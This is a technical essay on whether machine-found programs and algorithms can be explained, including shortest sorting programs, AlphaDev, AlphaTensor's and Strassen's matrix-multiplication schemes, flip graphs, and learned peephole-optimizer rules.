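AlphaDev's search returned a few example programs, which may or may not have been typical. Ullrich and Hack could check this for programs that sort three numbers because their search finds all the shortest ones.

It builds programs one instruction at a time and tracks what each unfinished program does to every possible order of the inputs. If two programs of the same length have the same effect, it keeps only one. It also drops any program that has lost one of the numbers or can't finish within the remaining instructions.

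The search chooses which program to extend next by counting how many different arrangements of the numbers each one leaves. Three numbers have six possible arrangements at the start. Ordering two of them leaves three, moving the largest to the end leaves two, and sorting them fully leaves one. A reader can also use the count to judge roughly how much each part of a finished program achieves.

A faster version of the search drops programs that lag behind on this count, at the risk of missing some of the shortest ones. On a notebook, it took much less time than AlphaDev had needed on a cluster of specialized processors:

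| Numbers to sort | Ullrich and Hack | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 11 minutes | about 17.5 hours |

There are 5,602 programs of the minimum length that sort three numbers, but they use only 23 different mixes of instructions. Many differ only in register names or the order of instructions. Explaining them all would probably require far fewer than 5,602 explanations, although two programs with the same mix may work differently.

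The programs differ more in speed than in length. In the standalone test, the fastest took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest took 10.9. The slowest has eight conditional moves instead of the usual six, and no unconditional moves between registers.

Ullrich and Hack print one of the shortest programs beside the ordinary network. It starts with a, b and c in rax, rbx and rcx, and here the destination comes first:

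| Instruction | What it does |
|---|---|
| mov rdi, rax | copies a |
| cmp rcx, rdi | compares c with a |
| cmovl rdi, rcx | leaves min(a, c) in rdi |
| cmovl rcx, rax | leaves max(a, c) in rcx |
| cmp rbx, rcx | compares b with max(a, c) |
| mov rax, rbx | copies b |
| cmovg rbx, rcx | leaves the smaller of those two in rbx |
| cmovg rcx, rax | leaves the largest number of all in rcx |
| cmp rax, rdi | compares b with min(a, c) |
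| cmovl rbx, rdi | copies min(a, c) into rbx if b is smaller |
| cmovg rax, rdi | copies min(a, c) into rax if b is greater |

The first eight instructions are two ordinary comparators, but the last three aren't a compare-and-swap. In a comparator, either both conditional moves run or neither does. Here exactly one runs, unless there is a tie:

| Where b belongs | rax before | rbx before | What the last part does |
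|---|---|---|---|
| smallest | b | b | copies the smaller of a and c into rbx |
| middle | b | b | copies the smaller of a and c into rax |
| largest | b | the larger of a and c | copies the smaller of a and c into rax |

If b equals the smaller of a and c, rax and rbx already hold the right values and neither move runs. Ullrich and Hack describe the last part with formulas built from minimums, maximums and an if-then-else, which are precise but take some effort to read. In Peters's terms, the program orders a and c, then inserts b, and it avoids a copy because the original b is still available. The rationale is the same as for AlphaDev's sort 3, although the listing looks different. Ullrich and Hack add that a compiler's usual methods of removing copies couldn't remove this one, because doing so depends on facts about minimums and maximums.

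They spent two weeks checking that no 19-instruction program can sort four numbers. The minimum is therefore 20 instructions, the length of five ordinary comparators. This fits Kutenin's remark that the trick cannot be applied in the best four-number networks. A search of more than a week found 2,233,360 programs of that length, with 63 different combinations of instructions, but it used the faster method and may have missed others.

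AlphaDev's shortest program for sorting five numbers has 42 instructions, or 32 without its five loads and five stores, but Ullrich and Hack give the minimum as about 33 and don't mention the difference. Their figure does match the 43-instruction version behind the library's C++, which has 33 instructions without loads and stores, 12 for its three ordinary swaps and 21 for its three partial sorts. They didn't prove that minimum, and their faster search could have missed a shorter program. AlphaDev could also use conditional moves for "less or equal" and "greater or equal", which their search left out, so the two counts may not be strictly comparable.

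## AlphaTensor's matrix-multiplication schemes

DeepMind presented AlphaTensor, a system that searches for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, eight months before it announced AlphaDev. AlphaTensor outputs multiplication schemes, which multiply sums of entries from one matrix by sums of entries from the other, then add those products to get the result. A scheme is easier to trace than AlphaDev's sorting code because it has no flags and never reuses a register. But it is hard to see why the products add up to the right answer, or how anyone could have thought of them.

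### Seven products instead of eight

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To find one entry of the product of two matrices, A and B, one multiplies each number in a row of A by the matching number in a column of B and adds the results. If a12 is the entry in row 1 and column 2 of A, and b21 is the entry in row 2 and column 1 of B, the top left entry of a 2×2 product is a11·b11 + a12·b21. The other three entries also take two multiplications each, so the whole product takes eight.

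In 1968 Volker Strassen set out to prove that no method for n×n matrices could use fewer multiplications than the ordinary one. He expected a general proof to be difficult, so he tried to prove it just for 2×2 matrices, according to *The geometry of rank decompositions of matrix multiplication I* (2016). Instead he found a way to multiply them with seven. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, number his products like this:

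```
m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
m2 = (a21 + a22) b11
m3 = a11 (b12 − b22)
m4 = a22 (b21 − b11)
m5 = (a11 + a12) b22
m6 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)
m7 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)

c11 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7
c12 = m3 + m5
c21 = m2 + m4
c22 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6
```

To check c11, multiply out its four products and see what remains:

| | a11·b11 | a11·b22 | a12·b21 | a12·b22 | a22·b11 | a22·b21 | a22·b22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
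| m1 | +1 | +1 | | | +1 | | +1 |
| + m4 | | | | | −1 | +1 | |
| − m5 | | −1 | | −1 | | | |
| + m7 | | | +1 | +1 | | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is a11·b11 + a12·b21, as required. Like Massalin's table for ordering two numbers, this calculation proves the result without explaining the idea behind it.

The scheme needs 18 additions and subtractions where the ordinary method needs four, so it is rarely worth using when the entries are single numbers. But the entries can also be blocks of a larger matrix. One can cut two large matrices into four blocks each and apply the scheme to the blocks, because it always keeps the factor from A on the left and the factor from B on the right. Multiplying large blocks takes far longer than adding them, so saving one multiplication in eight outweighs the extra additions. Cutting up the blocks again saves more. Two rounds reduce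 the number of multiplications for 4×4 matrices from 64 to 7 × 7 = 49, and with enough rounds the work for n×n matrices grows roughly as n^2.81 instead of n³.

A scheme's rank is the number of products it uses. Kauers and Moosbauer cite proofs that no scheme for 2×2 matrices has rank 6 and that Strassen's is essentially the only one of rank 7.

### Three tables and 64 equations

A computer stores a scheme as three tables of coefficients. They record how much of each entry of A and of B goes into each product, and how much of the product goes into each entry of the result:

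| Product | a11, a12, a21, a22 | b11, b12, b21, b22 | c11, c12, c21, c22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| m2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, −1 |
| m3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| m4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| m5 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1, 1, 0, 0 |
| m6 | −1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| m7 | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

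That is seven rows of 12 numbers, or 84 coefficients. A rank-47 scheme for 4×4 matrices has 47 rows of 48, or 2,256.

The scheme is correct if these numbers satisfy a fixed list of equations, which Kauers and Moosbauer call the Brent equations. There is one equation for every choice of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the result. For a11, b22 and c11, one multiplies their three coefficients in each row and adds the products. Row m1 gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, row m5 gives 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1, and every other row gives 0. The sum is 0, as required, because a11·b22 is not a term of c11. For a11, b11 and c11, only row m1 gives a nonzero product. The sum is 1, as required, because a11·b11 is a term of c11.

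An n×n matrix has n² entries, so a scheme must satisfy n² × n² × n² = n⁶ equations. That makes 64 equations for 2×2 matrices and 4,096 for 4×4. In the 2×2 case, eight of the equations have 1 on the right-hand side and the rest have 0. A computer can check them in an instant, whether or not anyone understands the scheme.

### A game of subtraction

In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), Fawzi, Balog and colleagues turned the search for a scheme into a single-player game. The game starts with a cube of numbers, with one cell for each equation, holding the value that equation should equal. For 2×2 matrices, eight cells contain 1 and 56 contain 0. On each move, AlphaTensor adds a product to the scheme by writing one row in each of the three tables, then subtracts that product's contribution from every cell. It wins when every cell is zero,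 because its products then satisfy all the equations.

The ordinary method wins in eight moves, each of which turns a 1 into a 0 and changes nothing else. Strassen's moves are messier. Playing m3 first changes four cells:

| Cell | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a11, b12, c12 | 1 | 0 |
| a11, b12, c22 | 0 | −1 |
| a11, b22, c12 | 0 | 1 |
| a11, b22, c22 | 0 | 1 |

The cube now has ten nonzero cells, so it looks further from solved than before. Later moves have to remove both these errors and the remaining 1s, and a player who looks at one move at a time can't easily tell a good product from a useless one.

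AlphaTensor usually has more than a trillion possible moves at each step. It chooses among them much as AlphaDev does, by looking ahead with the help of a neural network. It trained on its own games and on five million made-up puzzles, which are easy to produce because adding up random products gives a cube with a known solution. Training took about a week.

Each move costs one point, so the score depends only on the rank and not on whether the coefficients follow any pattern.

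### What AlphaTensor found

The result that attracted the most attention was a rank-47 scheme for 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Two rounds of Strassen's 1969 method use 49 products, and Fawzi and colleagues believe this scheme was the first to improve on that. For 5×5 matrices modulo 2, AlphaTensor reduced the rank from 98 to 96. In ordinary arithmetic, it found a way to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one with 76 products instead of 80. By combining its schemes, Fawzi and colleagues improved the records for more than 70 larger sizes.

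For 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor didn't find a scheme of rank below 49. But it found thousands of rank-49 schemes, where the only one known before was Strassen's applied twice. Counting them takes some care, because any scheme can be rewritten with different coefficients. If U is an invertible matrix and V its inverse, then AB = (AU)(VB), so a scheme applied to AU and VB also multiplies A and B. In their supplement, Fawzi and colleagues count 14,235 rank-49 schemes that cannot be turned into one another by such changes.

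These schemes are also less sparse. Each has between 455 and 636 non-zero coefficients out of 2,352, compared with 432 for Strassen's scheme applied twice. A scheme with more non-zero coefficients takes longer to read and generally needs more additions.

The rank-47 scheme works only modulo 2. Modulo 2, an unwanted term cancels whenever it appears an even number of times, but in ordinary arithmetic half of its appearances must have a minus sign. Fawzi and colleagues used a logic solver to look for suitable signs and proved that none would make their rank-47 schemes, or their rank-96 schemes for 5×5 matrices, work in ordinary arithmetic. This doesn't rule out other schemes of the same rank.

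### The results people could explain

DeepMind (2022) described AlphaTensor as eventually "surpassing the realm of human intuition". Fawzi and colleagues report statistics on the new schemes' symmetry and number of zeros, but don't explain why 47 products are enough.

"Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning" explains why one group of schemes, designed for a particular graphics processor, is fast, but not why the schemes give the right answer. They have rank 49 and use more additions than Strassen's scheme applied twice, but they run faster because the compiler can merge the additions with other operations.

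For two related problems, they worked out a general method from AlphaTensor's answers. One is multiplying a vector (a single column of numbers) by a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted one place. For size four, working modulo 17, AlphaTensor gave the same table of coefficients for the matrix and the vector. Here each column stands for one product:

| As AlphaTensor found it | With the columns reordered | As powers of 4 |
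|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4⁰, 4⁰, 4⁰, 4⁰ |
| 16, 13, 4, 1 | 1, 4, 16, 13 | 4⁰, 4¹, 4², 4³ |
| 1, 16, 16, 1 | 1, 16, 1, 16 | 4⁰, 4², 4⁴, 4⁶ |
| 16, 4, 13, 1 | 1, 13, 16, 4 | 4⁰, 4³, 4⁶, 4⁹ |

Reordering the columns makes the table symmetric. The researchers then noticed that every entry is a power of 4 modulo 17 (4³ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 13). In the last version, the exponent is the row number times the column number, counting from zero, which makes the table a Fourier transform. Mathematicians already knew that this was the best method for the problem, and that knowledge helped here, as it did with Peters and insertion sort.

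The other problem is multiplying a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, in which the entry in row j and column i is minus the entry in row i and column j. AlphaTensor found new schemes for this problem. It returned many different ones for small sizes, but in many of them one factor of each product was a single entry of the matrix or the vector. When that factor was the matrix entry in row i and column j, the other factor used only entries i and j of the vector. Fawzi and colleagues guessed that schemes of this form exist for every size, and proved it.

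The reason is clear from the 3×3 case. Let the entries above the diagonal be x, y and z, and the vector's entries b1, b2 and b3. Then the three results are:

```
P = x(b2 − b1)    Q = y(b3 − b1)    R = z(b3 − b2)

x·b2 + y·b3   =  P + Q + b1(x + y)
−x·b1 + z·b3  =  P + R + b2(z − x)
−y·b1 − z·b2  =  Q + R − b3(y + z)
```

Each of P, Q and R appears in two rows, because swapping the two positions changes the sign of both factors and leaves the product unchanged. This gives six products, no fewer than the ordinary method needs. But the last terms of the three rows add up to −(P + Q + R), so R can be computed from the other five products by addition. For size n, the same reasoning gives (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 products, about half of the n² that the best earlier methods needed. A person could have started from this idea, and anyone who knows it can write the scheme for any size.

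### Strassen's scheme from three arrows

For a long time, Strassen's scheme had no comparably simple explanation. Almost half a century after its discovery, Ikenmeyer and Lysikov still aimed "to understand it on a deep level" in *Strassen's 2x2 matrix multiplication algorithm* (2017). They wanted a proof based on the properties and symmetries of 2×2 matrices, without writing out the seven products. Grochow and Moore had offered what they called "the most transparent proof to date" in *Matrix multiplication algorithms from group orbits* (2016), and followed it with *Designing Strassen's algorithm* (2017).

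A short derivation based on symmetry uses a third matrix, C, to keep track of the results. Let T be the sum of all the terms aij·bjk·cki. The coefficient of cki in T is the entry in row i and column k of AB. A formula for T with seven terms, each a sum of a's times a sum of b's times a sum of c's, is therefore a scheme with seven products.

Let p1, p2 and p3 be the vectors of length 1 that point from the center of an equilateral triangle to its corners. They add up to zero. Let A[i,j] be the dot product of pi with A applied to pj, which is a sum of A's entries with fixed coefficients, and define B[i,j] and C[i,j] the same way. Adding up A[i,j] × B[j,k] × C[k,i] over all i, j and k gives 27/8 of T.

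That sum has 27 terms, far too many. The trick is to replace the factors with differences:

`(A[i,j] − A[i,i]) × (B[j,k] − B[j,j]) × (C[k,i] − C[k,k])`

The first factor is zero when i = j, the second when j = k, and the third when k = i. This leaves only the six terms in which i, j and k are all different.

The replacement also changes the sum slightly. Multiplying out the brackets gives eight groups of terms, and six of these vanish because the arrows add up to zero. The remaining two are the original sum, which is 27/8 of T, and −27/8 times (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)(c11 + c22). Therefore T equals that product plus 8/27 of the new six-term sum, for a total of seven terms.

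The extra product is Strassen's m1, with the same coefficients. The other six look different from Strassen's, but a change of coordinates turns one scheme into the other, because there is essentially only one scheme of rank 7. Rearranging the three arrows turns any of the six into any other, so a reader has only two kinds of product to understand.

The same calculation works for n×n matrices with n + 1 arrows and gives n³ − n + 1 products, the number that Grochow and Moore report, but it doesn't lead to the best schemes for matrices larger than 2×2. For 3×3 matrices it gives 25 products, while the record is 23. For 4×4 it gives 61, many more than using Strassen's scheme twice.

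New derivations of Strassen's scheme are still appearing, including *Strassen 2×2 Matrix Multiplication from a 3-dimensional Volume Form* and *Strassen's algorithm via orbit flip graphs* (both 2025).

### Seventeen thousand ways to multiply 3×3 matrices

The best known rank for 3×3 matrices has been 23 since Julian Laderman found a scheme in 1976, although the strongest lower bound that Kauers and Moosbauer cite is 19. *A New General-Purpose Method to Multiply 3x3 Matrices Using Only 23 Multiplications* (2011) prints Laderman's products. Some are simple, such as a13·b31, which is also one of the 27 products in the ordinary method. Others look like this:

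`(a11 − a12 − a13 + a21 − a22 − a32 − a33) × (−b22)`

Later work used symmetry to derive Laderman's scheme from a variant of Strassen's (cited in Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*).

There are now many more schemes to explain. Modulo 2, every coefficient is 0 or 1, so the 729 equations for 3×3 matrices become a logic puzzle with 621 true-or-false unknowns. In *Local Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication*, Heule, Kauers and Seidl (2019) gave this puzzle to SAT solvers, programs that search for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. Using about 35 years of processor time, they found more than 13,000 new schemes, no two of them equivalent. According to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019), four schemes were known before, and most of the new ones also work in ordinary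 arithmetic once their coefficients are given suitable signs. The follow-up paper, *New ways to multiply 3 x 3-matrices* (2019), puts the total at 17,000.

All these schemes have rank 23. Nobody is likely to write 17,000 rationales, and some schemes may not have one worth writing. With so many solutions, a particular set of coefficients may be largely an accident of where the search stopped. It would be more useful to know why 23 products work and whether 22 could be enough, but collecting schemes hasn't answered either question.

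### Flip graphs

Kauers and Moosbauer took a different approach, moving from one correct scheme to another in small steps. Their basic step, the flip, needs two products that share a factor. If x is a sum of entries of A, y and y′ are sums of entries of B, and z and z′ stand for the entries of the result that each product goes into, then

`x·y·z + x·y′·z′ = x·(y + y′)·z + x·y′·(z′ − z)`

Expanding the right-hand side produces an extra x·y′·z that cancels. In the ordinary method for 2×2 matrices, for instance, a11·b11 is added to c11 and a11·b12 is added to c12. After a flip, the first product becomes a11(b11 + b12) and is still added to c11, so the second product must also be subtracted from c11. The flip doesn't change the result or the number of products.

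A flip can make it possible to merge two products. If both compute x·y but add it to different places in the result, the scheme can compute x·y once and use it in both places. Kauers and Moosbauer call this a reduction. Their flip graph connects each scheme to those that a single flip or reduction can produce, and their program moves through the graph at random, taking a reduction whenever it finds one.

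For 2×2 matrices modulo 2, the part of the graph that contains the ordinary method has 272 schemes, counting those that differ only by a change of coordinates as one. Strassen's scheme is eight steps from the ordinary method. Kauers and Moosbauer write that the flip graph "offers a new explanation for the existence of Strassen's algorithm". The path between the two schemes is a proof that a patient reader can follow, since the ordinary method is correct and each step preserves correctness. It is weaker as a rationale, because nothing in the first few flips shows that a reduction is coming, and the paper leaves open whether there is a systematic way to find one.

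The same argument connects some, but not all, other good schemes to the ordinary method. No flip changes Laderman's scheme into another one, so the flip graph gives little information about where it came from, although symmetry can explain the scheme.

Flips worked very well as a search method. Kauers and Moosbauer first replied to AlphaTensor within weeks, in a note that called its 5×5 method "the FBHHRBNRSSSHK-algorithm", after its 13 authors' initials. When their search started from the ordinary method for 5×5 matrices modulo 2, it got stuck at 97 products, one more than AlphaTensor's scheme. When it started from AlphaTensor's scheme, it reached 95 within seconds. They also converted one of their own 97-product schemes to work in ordinary arithmetic, where the record had been 98. Multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×5 one took them 60 products modulo 2 and 62 in general, compared with AlphaTensor's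 63.

For 4×4 matrices modulo 2, a search that started from the ordinary method and made a long series of small changes reached rank 47 without AlphaTensor's help. It collected more than 100,000 such schemes, so finding one doesn't require a neural network or any insight into matrices. Attempts to extend each scheme to arithmetic modulo 4, which would be a first step toward ordinary numbers, all failed. This suggests that the restriction to arithmetic modulo 2 isn't peculiar to the schemes AlphaTensor found, but it doesn't explain why the restriction exists.

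Kauers later tested flips on polynomial multiplication, a better understood problem, to learn about flip graphs rather than polynomials. In *Flip Graphs for Polynomial Multiplication*, Chen and Kauers (2025) used flips to derive Karatsuba's algorithm, a classic method that multiplies two expressions of the form a + bx with three multiplications instead of four. Other researchers have extended the flip graph method to larger matrices, for example in *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025).

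### Forty-eight products for 4×4

In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to rewrite source code, found a rank-48 scheme for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices. Dumas and colleagues note an earlier announcement of a similar result. An older method by Shmuel Winograd also uses 48 multiplications, but it assumes that xy = yx. Matrices don't generally obey that rule, so Winograd's method can't be applied recursively to blocks to save more multiplications.

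Dumas and colleagues showed that AlphaEvolve's scheme doesn't need the complex numbers in its coefficients. They first illustrated the point by introducing i into Strassen's scheme, which doesn't need it either. Changing coordinates with a matrix that contains i turns the factor a11 + a22 in m1 into a11 − i·a22, and i then appears in most of the other products as well. Someone who saw only this version could needlessly spend a long time trying to work out the role of i. The researchers then found a change of coordinates that removes i from AlphaEvolve's scheme. The result has 48 products and uses only fractions and whole numbers, so it also works for ordinary matrices.

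The complex numbers served no purpose, like the sign bit in some of GSO's sequences. A careful reader can find such a detail in a short instruction sequence by tracing a few values, but discovering that the complex numbers were unnecessary took a search for three suitable 4×4 matrices.

Dumas and colleagues also studied the scheme's symmetries, the changes of coordinates that shuffle its 48 products but leave the scheme as a whole unchanged. For Strassen's scheme, the symmetries lead almost directly to the derivation with three arrows. The rank-48 scheme also has many symmetries, and the paper gives four from which others follow, but nobody has yet turned them into a comparable derivation. Dumas and colleagues write that the "structural origins" of the symmetry groups of this and several other well-known schemes, including Strassen's, "remain unclear".

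Later papers have mostly made the scheme more practical. Dumas and colleagues' running-time formula implies that their direct version needs 315 additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants besides its 48 products. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces that to 204. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a version with smaller rounding errors. Reducing the number of additions, however, doesn't explain why 48 products are enough.

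It is also unclear whether 48 is the smallest possible rank. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) gives the current lower and upper bounds as 34 and 48. An explanation of why 48 works may have to wait until mathematicians know whether 47 or 40 would work too.

No one appears to have published a rationale from which a person could have derived AlphaTensor's rank-47 scheme, or any of its other record schemes for multiplying two general matrices. The closest thing is a path of flips from the ordinary method, which a computer found by a random walk. AlphaTensor's method for skew-symmetric matrices does have such a rationale, which its developers worked out by comparing small cases. For 4×4 matrices, an explanation would also have to account for why the 47-product scheme works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, while Dumas and colleagues' 48-product scheme works everywhere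 else.

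## Whether short code becomes unreadable as it grows

The table lists some of the outputs in order of size, with matrix schemes at the end. Each has the deepest explanation that its authors or other readers have published:

| Output | Size | Explanation reached | Who supplied it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO's signum | 3 instructions | none | – | – |
| Massalin's signum | 4 instructions | trace, close to a proof | Massalin | came with the code |
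| STOKE's Montgomery multiplication | 11 instructions | rationale in outline | Schkufza and colleagues | came with the code |
| AlphaDev's sort 3 | 17 instructions | rationale | Kutenin, then Mankowitz and colleagues | under a year after the C++ version appeared |
| Massalin's decimal converter | 18 instructions | rationale | Massalin | came with the code |
| AlphaDev's VarSort4 | 37 instructions | rationale for the overall plan | Mankowitz and colleagues | came with the results |
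| AlphaDev's sort 5, as used in libc++ | 43 instructions | most of a rationale, as six named steps | Tunney | about 17 months after the C++ version appeared |
| AlphaDev's VarSort5 | 63 instructions | exhaustive tests only | Mankowitz and colleagues | came with the results |
| Strassen's 2×2 scheme | 7 products | rationale | Grochow and Moore, among others | almost 50 years |
| AlphaTensor's 4×4 scheme modulo 2 | 47 products | proof only | Fawzi and colleagues | no rationale after four years |

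Length is a poor guide to how well people have explained these programs. The 18-instruction converter has a full rationale. The three-instruction signum appeared in a table without explanation, although a few sentences are enough to explain it. Strassen's scheme fits on eleven lines, but explaining it took half a century.

The comparison is rough because the rows count different things, such as instructions and products in a multiplication scheme. Entries marked "came with the code" may leave out weeks of work before publication, and the other times depend on how many people were trying.

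The table also covers only short code, because searches rarely produce more than a few dozen instructions. When STOKE appeared, the blog Shape of Code wrote that earlier superoptimizer research had concentrated on fairly short sequences, and that superoptimizers would need to handle longer ones to be really useful. Evidence about longer code has to come from programs that people or machines assembled from small parts.

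### What makes length costly

A value is live if a later instruction will read it. Someone tracing a program needs a column for each live value, and short sequences don't need many. In *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers*, Bansal and Aiken (2006) found that more than half of the eight-instruction sequences they examined from compiled programs used fewer than four registers. A program that sorts five numbers needs at least five registers, and Tunney's ARM version used 11. Unless the code also keeps values in memory, the number of columns levels off as the code grows, because x86-64 has only 16 general-purpose registers.

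The effort of remembering earlier facts has no fixed limit as a program grows. AlphaDev's copy move, for example, relies on comparators elsewhere in an eight-number sorting network. A reader who doesn't know which earlier instruction matters may have to consider them all. A 17-instruction program has 136 pairs of an earlier and a later instruction, and a 63-instruction program has 1,953.

Readers also lose track of where one part ends and the next begins. Massalin built the decimal converter in three pieces, each with a purpose that can be described in one sentence. A search that scores only length or speed does not reward keeping the instructions for one purpose together, or keeping a value in the same register. In AlphaDev's 42-instruction sort 5, nothing marks where a register changes role.

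No experiment has measured these difficulties in readers of superoptimized code. But if they are the main ones, readability should depend more on a program's structure than on its length.

### Thousands of small rules

A peephole optimizer improves a program a few instructions at a time, using a list of replacement rules. One rule might delete the second of two copies if it only puts a value back where it came from. People usually write these rules by hand, and a compiler may have a few hundred. Bansal and Aiken built a superoptimizer that finds the rules itself:

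1. It collects short instruction sequences from compiled programs and records which registers are live at the end of each.
2. It renames the registers and constants in order of appearance, so that sequences that differ only in names count as one. With eight registers, a single copy instruction has 56 versions.
3. It runs each sequence on two random machine states and turns the results into a number, the sequence's fingerprint.
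4. It generates every possible sequence of up to three instructions and looks for matching fingerprints.
5. It runs each matching pair on 18 more machine states, then uses a logic solver to prove that the two sequences are equivalent.
6. It stores the cheaper sequence as a replacement for the other.

There are about 162 billion three-instruction sequences. Renaming and leaving out instructions that have more efficient equivalents reduces this to 3.1 billion. At the 500,000 sequences a second that Bansal and Aiken report, a single processor could go through them in under two hours. If the number of sequences kept growing at the same rate, searching those with four instructions would take about six months. Direct search becomes impractical at shorter lengths here than it did for Massalin, because this system allows roughly 300 kinds of instruction instead of 10 to 15.

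It found about 3,000 rules that make code smaller and 2,100 that make it faster. These are three of them, with the destination last:

| Before | After | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| sub eax, ecx; mov ecx, eax; dec eax | not eax; add ecx, eax | flipping every bit of eax gives −eax − 1 |
| mov eax, ecx; mov edx, eax; mov ecx, edx | xchg eax, edx | both swap eax and edx |
| setg al; movzbl al, eax; dec eax; and eax, esi | mov 0, eax; cmovg eax, esi | both set esi to zero if the comparison came out "greater" |

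The last rule makes the code easier to read by replacing GCC's mask, a technique Massalin's programs also use, with a plain conditional move. All three rules have preconditions about live registers. For example, the swap is valid only if no later code reads ecx, where the original code left a copy of eax.

Another example in the paper adds eight bytes from an array to a running total. The replacement uses a vector instruction that can add all eight at once. Its last printed instruction overwrites the old total with the result, so either the total starts at zero or the listing leaves something out.

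Nobody has to understand thousands of rules to follow most of what they do. Bansal and Aiken counted how often the optimizer used each rule on a standard set of test programs:

| Times used | Rules | Total uses |
|---|---|---|
| more than 1,000 | 8 | 18,679 |
| 201–1,000 | 7 | 4,098 |
| 51–200 | 33 | 2,823 |
| 11–50 | 82 | 1,737 |
| 1–10 | 474 | 1,256 |

(The paper's text gives five rules in the top group, not eight.) By these figures, 15 rules account for about 80% of the changes, while the 474 rarest account for about 4%. The rules also work on new programs. Trained only on the test programs, the optimizer could still make 97% of its improvements to the Firefox browser.

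Small rules can add up to a large change. This unoptimized code goes through a linked list, a chain of items that each hold a number and the address of the next item, and doubles each number. The address of the current item, called head, is in memory at 8(ebp):

```
1  movl 8(ebp), edx     loads the current address into edx
2  movl 8(ebp), eax     loads it into eax as well
3  movl (eax), eax      loads the item's number
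4  sall eax             doubles it
5  movl eax, (edx)      stores it back in the item
6  movl 8(ebp), eax     loads the current address again
7  movl 4(eax), eax     loads the next item's address
8  movl eax, 8(ebp)     makes that the current address
9  cmpl 0, 8(ebp)       checks for the end of the list
```

The optimizer reduces these nine instructions to five:

| Change | Why it is safe |
|---|---|
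| line 2 copies edx instead of reading memory | edx already holds head |
| line 9 checks eax instead of reading memory | line 8 has just stored eax there |
| lines 2 to 5 become one instruction that doubles the number in memory | nothing later needs the number in eax |
| line 6 copies edx instead of reading memory | doubling the number can't have changed head |
| lines 6 and 7 become one instruction that reads the address through edx | eax would only have held a copy of edx |
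| lines 7 to 9 use edx in place of eax | nothing later needs the old value of edx |

Each step is simple enough to check on its own. The fourth depends on a fact from outside the code, namely that an item in the list never occupies the same memory as head. The optimizer infers this from the types of the operands.

A reader with this list could follow the whole change, but someone with only the five final instructions would have to reconstruct it. An ordinary optimizing compiler, however, needs only three instructions because it keeps `head` in a register across loop iterations. No rule that looks at a few instructions at a time can find that improvement.

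The approach extends to whole programs. In *Binary Translation Using Peephole Superoptimizers* (2008), Bansal and Aiken used learned rules to translate programs from PowerPC to x86. On large test programs, the translated code ran at a median of 67% of the speed of code compiled directly for x86. These programs are far longer than anything a superoptimizer could find in a single search, but their overall plan still comes from the people who wrote them.

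### Comparators as a larger unit

A long program that implements a sorting network stays manageable because it repeats one unit, the comparator. A reader who has understood the four-instruction swap can treat every comparator as a single step. Comparators also make a network much easier to check, because a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list (the zero-one principle).

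jix.one's *Proving 50-Year-Old Sorting Networks Optimal* (2021) explains the principle with a network that doesn't work. It compares positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 2, then 3 and 4. Given 4, 1, 3, 2, it returns 1, 3, 2, 4. Now replace every number with 1 if it is at least 3, and with 0 otherwise:

| | Original numbers | Zeros and ones |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 4, 1, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
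| Output | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

If a sorting network fails to sort some list of numbers, it also fails to sort some list of zeros and ones. To find such a list, one can take two outputs that are in the wrong order, choose a dividing line between them, and replace every input number below the line with zero and the rest with one. A comparator only puts the smaller of two numbers first, and the replacement never reverses the order of two numbers, so replacing them before the network runs gives the same result as replacing them afterward. The output therefore still has a one ahead of a zero.

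There are 2ⁿ lists of n zeros and ones, compared with n! orders of n different numbers. The difference becomes enormous as n grows:

| Numbers to sort | Comparators in the best known network | Zero-one lists | Orders without ties | Orders with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 32 | 120 | 541 |
| 8 | 19 | 256 | 40,320 | 545,835 |
| 12 | 39 | 4,096 | about 479 million | about 28 billion |
| 16 | 60 | 65,536 | about 2 × 10¹³ | about 5 × 10¹⁵ |

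The network for 16 numbers takes at least 272 instructions, counting four for each comparator and a load and a store for each number. That is more than four times as long as AlphaDev's longest routine, but a computer can check it in a fraction of a second.

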